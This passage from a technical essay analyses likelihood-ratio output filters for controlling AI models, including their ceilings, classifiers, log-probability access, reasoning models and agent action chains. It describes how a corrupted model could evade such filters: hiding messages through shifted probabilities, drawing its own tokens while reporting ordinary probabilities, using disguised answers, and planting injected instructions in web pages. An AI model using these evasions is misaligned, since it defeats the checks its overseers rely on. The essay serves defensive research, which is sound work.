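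The filter in that proof receives only the prompt and the answer. A likelihood filter also uses both models' probabilities, and the operator can draw the tokens with its own random numbers, as Kalai and colleagues require. Because the corrupted model doesn't control those numbers, it could send a locked message only by making certain answers more probable, as with the hidden messages in consensus sampling, and the filter limits how much more probable it can make them. If the corrupted model drew its own tokens and reported ordinary probabilities, the ratios would look normal and the attack would succeed.

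Disguised prompts don't defeat a likelihood filter whose reference model takes no prompt, but the operator needs a reference model it can trust. Ball and colleagues argue that if a trusted AI system has to be as capable as the model it guards, the operator could use the trusted system to do the work instead. A reference model can be weaker than the model it filters because it only scores answers, but VALID's results show that a weak one rejects many good answers.

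### Judging meaning and limiting probability

A classifier filter doesn't guarantee any limit, across all prompts, on the probability of releasing harmful text. If one harmful text passes the classifier and some prompt makes the working model write that text every time, the system releases it with probability 1 on that prompt. Months of testing can show that such a combination is hard to find, but they can't bound the probability of release on the worst prompt.

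A likelihood test limits the worst case, but it measures only how typical an answer is of the reference model. A good classifier could catch the dangerous dose that VALID might let through, because it can check the number against the question and what it has learned about the drug. But a correct answer about a rare disease can pass the classifier and fail the ratio test, because the disease's name seldom appears in the reference model's training data.

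The difference also affects refusals. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, but to stop most of Llama's off-topic answers, VALID had to refuse at least 10% of Llama's medical answers. Anthropic's task was easier in one respect, because weapons questions are a small part of ordinary traffic, while VALID has to reject every subject except one.

An operator can require answers to pass both the likelihood test and the classifier. This lowers the ceiling to $T\,c\,G(F\cap A)$, where $A$ is the set of texts the classifier accepts (see the discussion of PRISM's classifier). But an exchange classifier may reject a disguised answer with one prompt and accept it with another, so an attacker can influence what belongs to $A$ by choosing the prompt. A ceiling that holds for all prompts can therefore exclude only the texts that the classifier rejects with every prompt.

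The operator could get around this by using two classifiers. One would read only the answer, so its rejections would lower the ceiling for every prompt. The other would read the whole exchange and catch disguised answers, which would reduce the harm from known attacks without changing the proven ceiling.

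## What it takes to run such a filter

A classifier needs only the text of an answer and perhaps the prompt. Most likelihood tests also need the working model's token probabilities, to calculate how likely it was to produce that text. In 2026, OpenAI and Google withheld these probabilities for several of their models. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't require them, because its limit depends only on the number of samples.

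### Which models reveal their probabilities

Developers who use a company's model over the internet can sometimes request log probabilities along with the text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log probabilities or custom temperature settings, according to its *Changelog* (2026). For the other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to omit the request for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which they can't do with GPT-6.1 Sol.

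Google offered log probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them for the 3.X models. Dong (2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log probabilities had worked with preview versions of two Gemini 3 models until the service began returning an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log probabilities for the 3.X models.

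| Model | Log probabilities for outside developers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Open-weight models on the operator's own computers | Yes |

OpenAI and Google can still filter their own models' outputs, since they have the probabilities. Anyone else who wants to run a likelihood filter on the outputs of these companies' best models depends on interfaces that the companies can change at any time.

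For consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues assume that every model can score any text, including text that another model wrote. The interface Dong described is not enough for this, because it returned probabilities only for the tokens that Gemini had just chosen and their top alternatives.

### The distribution that the sampler used

Even with an open-weight model, an operator can filter on the wrong log probabilities. By default, vLLM, a program for running such models, returns log probabilities from before it applies temperature and other adjustments. A likelihood filter needs the adjusted values, which vLLM returns under a separate "processed" setting.

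Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these values and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the probabilities are the same at every step and a 200-token answer always takes the most likely token, the unadjusted numbers understate the answer's probability by a factor of about $10^{23}$. An operator who uses them will underestimate the ceiling by the same factor.

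Truncation causes the same error. With a top-p setting of 0.9, the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This can raise each token's probability by a factor of up to 1.11, which compounds to about 1.4 billion over 200 tokens. The operator should not truncate the reference model, because a single token with zero reference probability would make the filter reject the whole answer.

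At a temperature of zero, the working model always gives the same answer, with probability 1. The hard rule releases that answer only if $c\,G(y)$ is at least 1, and a ceiling that high doesn't limit the answer's probability. The ceiling is therefore useful only if the working model's answers are somewhat random.

The filter is also harder to run when the two models have different vocabularies. The same text can correspond to several token sequences, and if the operator compares each sequence with the same reference probability for the text, their ceilings add up. The operator can prevent this by rejecting any answer that isn't split into tokens in the standard way.

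### Models that reason before they answer

Many models write a passage of reasoning, $z$, before the answer, $y$, and the user sees only the answer. Its probability given the prompt is a sum over every passage that the model could have written:

$$L(y\mid x)=\sum_z L(z\mid x)\,L(y\mid x,z).$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the answer's probability when the model doesn't reason, so scoring the answer with reasoning switched off would test the wrong distribution. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) has models reason in sequences of specially added tokens, and describes the sum as intractable even though those sequences have a maximum length.

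The experiments on VALID and PRISM used models that answer directly. What follows is a derivation from VALID's proof, not a published result. The operator can test the answer's probability given the reasoning that the model actually wrote, and release $y$ if

$$L(y\mid x,z)\le c\,G(y).$$

For any particular $z$, a single attempt then releases $y$ with probability at most $c\,G(y)$. Averaging over $z$ can't raise this limit, so over $T$ attempts with fresh reasoning,

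$$M(y\mid x)\le T\sum_z L(z\mid x)\,c\,G(y)=T\,c\,G(y).$$

The ceiling is the same as before, and the filter doesn't have to compute the intractable sum, but it usually rejects more good answers. Suppose 1,000 wordings of an answer are equally good, the model produces each equally often, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1 in 2,000. The true ratio is 2, so a cap of 4 would pass them all. But if the model drafts its answer while reasoning and then copies the draft, $L(y\mid x,z)$ is close to 1 and the tested ratio is about 2,000. The hard rule then rejects every answer, and the smooth rule accepts about one in 500.

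On average, the tested log ratio exceeds the true one by the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, which is the number of bits the reasoning reveals about the answer. In the example, this is about 10 bits.

There is some evidence that answers depend on the written reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, compared each answer's probability after its own reasoning with its probability after reasoning of similar length from other questions. For every model tested, the probability was lower on average with the swapped reasoning. This does not show that the reasoning nearly determines the answer's wording.

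Extra computation can recover part of the loss. The model writes $K$ passages of reasoning, the program picks one at random to continue into an answer, and the filter tests the answer's average probability over all $K$ passages. Given those $K$ passages, this average is exactly the probability of drawing that answer, so the proof still holds. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also averages over sampled reasoning, but does so to favour answers that many lines of reasoning support.

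The answer's average probability across K passages is at least $1/K$ of its probability under the chosen passage, so using 64 passages lowers the log ratio by at most 6 bits. That isn't enough for the answers in the example to pass the hard rule.

Showing the reasoning to the reference model would also bring the two probabilities closer. But the untrusted working model would then write part of the reference model's prompt, and could include the forbidden text there for the reference model to copy.

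### Attempts, delay and computing

If each attempt fails with probability $\varphi$, the formulas from the first worked example give these results for a limit of three attempts:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average number of attempts | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 21.6% |

These figures assume that $\varphi$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose instead that the filter rejects every answer to one prompt in ten and accepts every answer to the others. The rejection rate averaged over prompts is still 10%, but the system abstains on 10% of requests and makes 1.2 attempts on average. VALID's results suggest that rejections cluster on certain prompts. Allowing five attempts only halved its false refusal rate, whereas a 10% rate uniform across prompts would have fallen to one in 100,000.

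Hostile prompts can require the most computation, because if the filter rejects everything the working model writes in response, the system uses all $T$ attempts and returns nothing.

Unlike token-level control, a whole-answer filter can't stream, so users also have to wait. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to generate. With $\varphi=0.6$, the average wait is about 20 seconds, and an answer that needs a third attempt takes 30 seconds.

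An operator can shorten the wait by running all $T$ attempts at once, but this always uses the compute for all of them. If several answers pass, the system can choose among them by any method, such as picking the one a reward model scores highest. The ceiling of $T\,c\,G(y)$ still holds, because the system can release $y$ only if at least one attempt produces $y$ and the filter accepts it.

With a fixed cap, the operator can also stop an attempt as soon as the ratio for the text so far exceeds the cap. This saves computation and keeps the ceiling, but it rejects some answers whose ratio would have fallen back within the cap by the end.

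Scoring an answer takes little compute if the reference model is small. VALID's medical reference model is about 2% the size of its working model, and it can score every token of a finished answer in one pass. Emde and colleagues describe the overhead as limited, apart from retries and training the reference model. Consensus sampling takes more compute because all $k$ models, which may all be large, score every candidate.

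Retries take many more tokens when the model reasons before answering. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, an average of 1.96 attempts takes about 10,800 tokens. Reusing the reasoning would avoid most of the tokens that retries add, but if the reasoning almost completely determines the answer, the next attempt will probably produce the same one.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, already uses a similar test. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability $q(v)$ and the large model gives it $p(v)$, the program accepts the token with probability

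$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right).$$

After a rejection, speculative decoding draws a replacement token in proportion to the amount by which $p$ exceeds $q$. This is the smooth acceptance rule with a cap of 1, applied to each token, but here the small model proposes tokens and the large model checks them. The final text follows the large model's distribution exactly, so speculative decoding saves time without making the large model any safer. If the small model also served as the reference model, and both models saw the prompt, a filter could reuse many of the probabilities already computed.

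### A year of requests

Each ceiling applies to one request, so an operator has to add up the ceilings for all requests. At the rate in VALID's example, 10 requests per second, there are about 315 million requests a year. The table shows what different event bounds allow in a year.

| Ceiling per request | Forbidden answers per year, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0018 | up to 568,000 | no useful limit |
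| $10^{-6}$ | up to 315 | no useful limit |
| $10^{-9}$ | up to 0.32 | up to 32% |
| $10^{-12}$ | up to 0.0003 | up to 0.03% |

These limits hold even if an attacker learns from each answer, as long as every request has the same ceiling whatever came before it. VALID's certificate doesn't imply these limits, because it limits each text separately.

The ceiling of 0.0018 comes from the 10,000 harmless samples in the first section. If one request in 1,000 were hostile and the others carried negligible risk, that ceiling would still allow 568 forbidden answers a year.

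Sampling is an impractical way to establish a much lower ceiling. To keep the yearly chance of any forbidden answer below 1%, the operator would need a ceiling of about $3.2\times10^{-11}$. With $Tc=6$, confirming that ceiling with 95% confidence would take about 570 billion harmless samples from the reference model, as many answers as the service would give in 1,800 years.

Some harms allow a theoretical estimate instead. Consensus sampling with four rounds caps the probability that an output contains a particular 64-bit message at $2^{-62}$, so the chance that at least one output during the year contains it is below one in ten billion. But each call can leak 2.3 bits, which adds up to about 90 megabytes a year if someone collects all the outputs. Users can also assemble a copyrighted book from many short answers.

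### Agents and long chains of actions

An agent carries out a task through a chain of actions, such as running commands, reading web pages and sending messages. Let $a_t$ be its action at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything that has happened before, including the results of earlier actions. The chance of each result is the same whichever model chose the action, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio:

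$$\frac{L(\text{chain})}{G(\text{chain})}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{L(a_t\mid h_t)}{G(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Suppose a filter with a cap of 2 and three attempts checks each action, so that no action is more than six times as likely as under the reference model. If a single action, such as deleting a database, would cause the harm, the operator can bound the total risk by adding up the limits on the risk at each step. If the reference model's chance of taking such an action is at most $10^{-9}$ at every step, the risk over 100 steps is at most $100\times6\times10^{-9}=6\times10^{-7}$.

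If the harm comes from a combination of actions that each look harmless, the limits on the individual actions multiply, as they do when best-of-$n$ selects at every step. With a limit of 6 per step, a 100-step plan could be up to $6^{100}$, or about $10^{78}$, times as likely as under the reference model.

A budget for the whole chain avoids this growth. The program multiplies the ratios as the agent works, allows one attempt per step, and stops to ask a person if the next action would push the product above $c$. No chain of actions, however long, can then be more than $c$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. But ordinary work also uses up the budget. If the working model gives each sensible action a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.2, each step uses 2 bits, so a budget of 20 bits lasts ten steps. Hidden reasoning would usually make each step use more bits.

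The reference model also needs the history as input, because whether deleting a file is right or disastrous can depend on the situation. But the history may contain a web page that an attacker wrote, and instructions on that page could make a harmful action likely under the reference model too. The ceiling on the probability of a harmful action then depends on how well the reference model resists such instructions.

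In the closest experiment on agents, the one with the silent teacher, an agent used most of its allowed KL divergence early so that its later silence would add little. That experiment limited the average log ratio and involved no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about filters that limit the largest ratio.

OpenAI describes a different kind of check for its agents. In October 2026, it added an option that has a model approve or deny an agent's tool requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor for misalignment in parallel with the agent and can stop a conversation for review. Because the agent keeps working while it is monitored, a harmful action could take effect before the monitor catches it. A likelihood filter would have to test each action before the agent carried it out.
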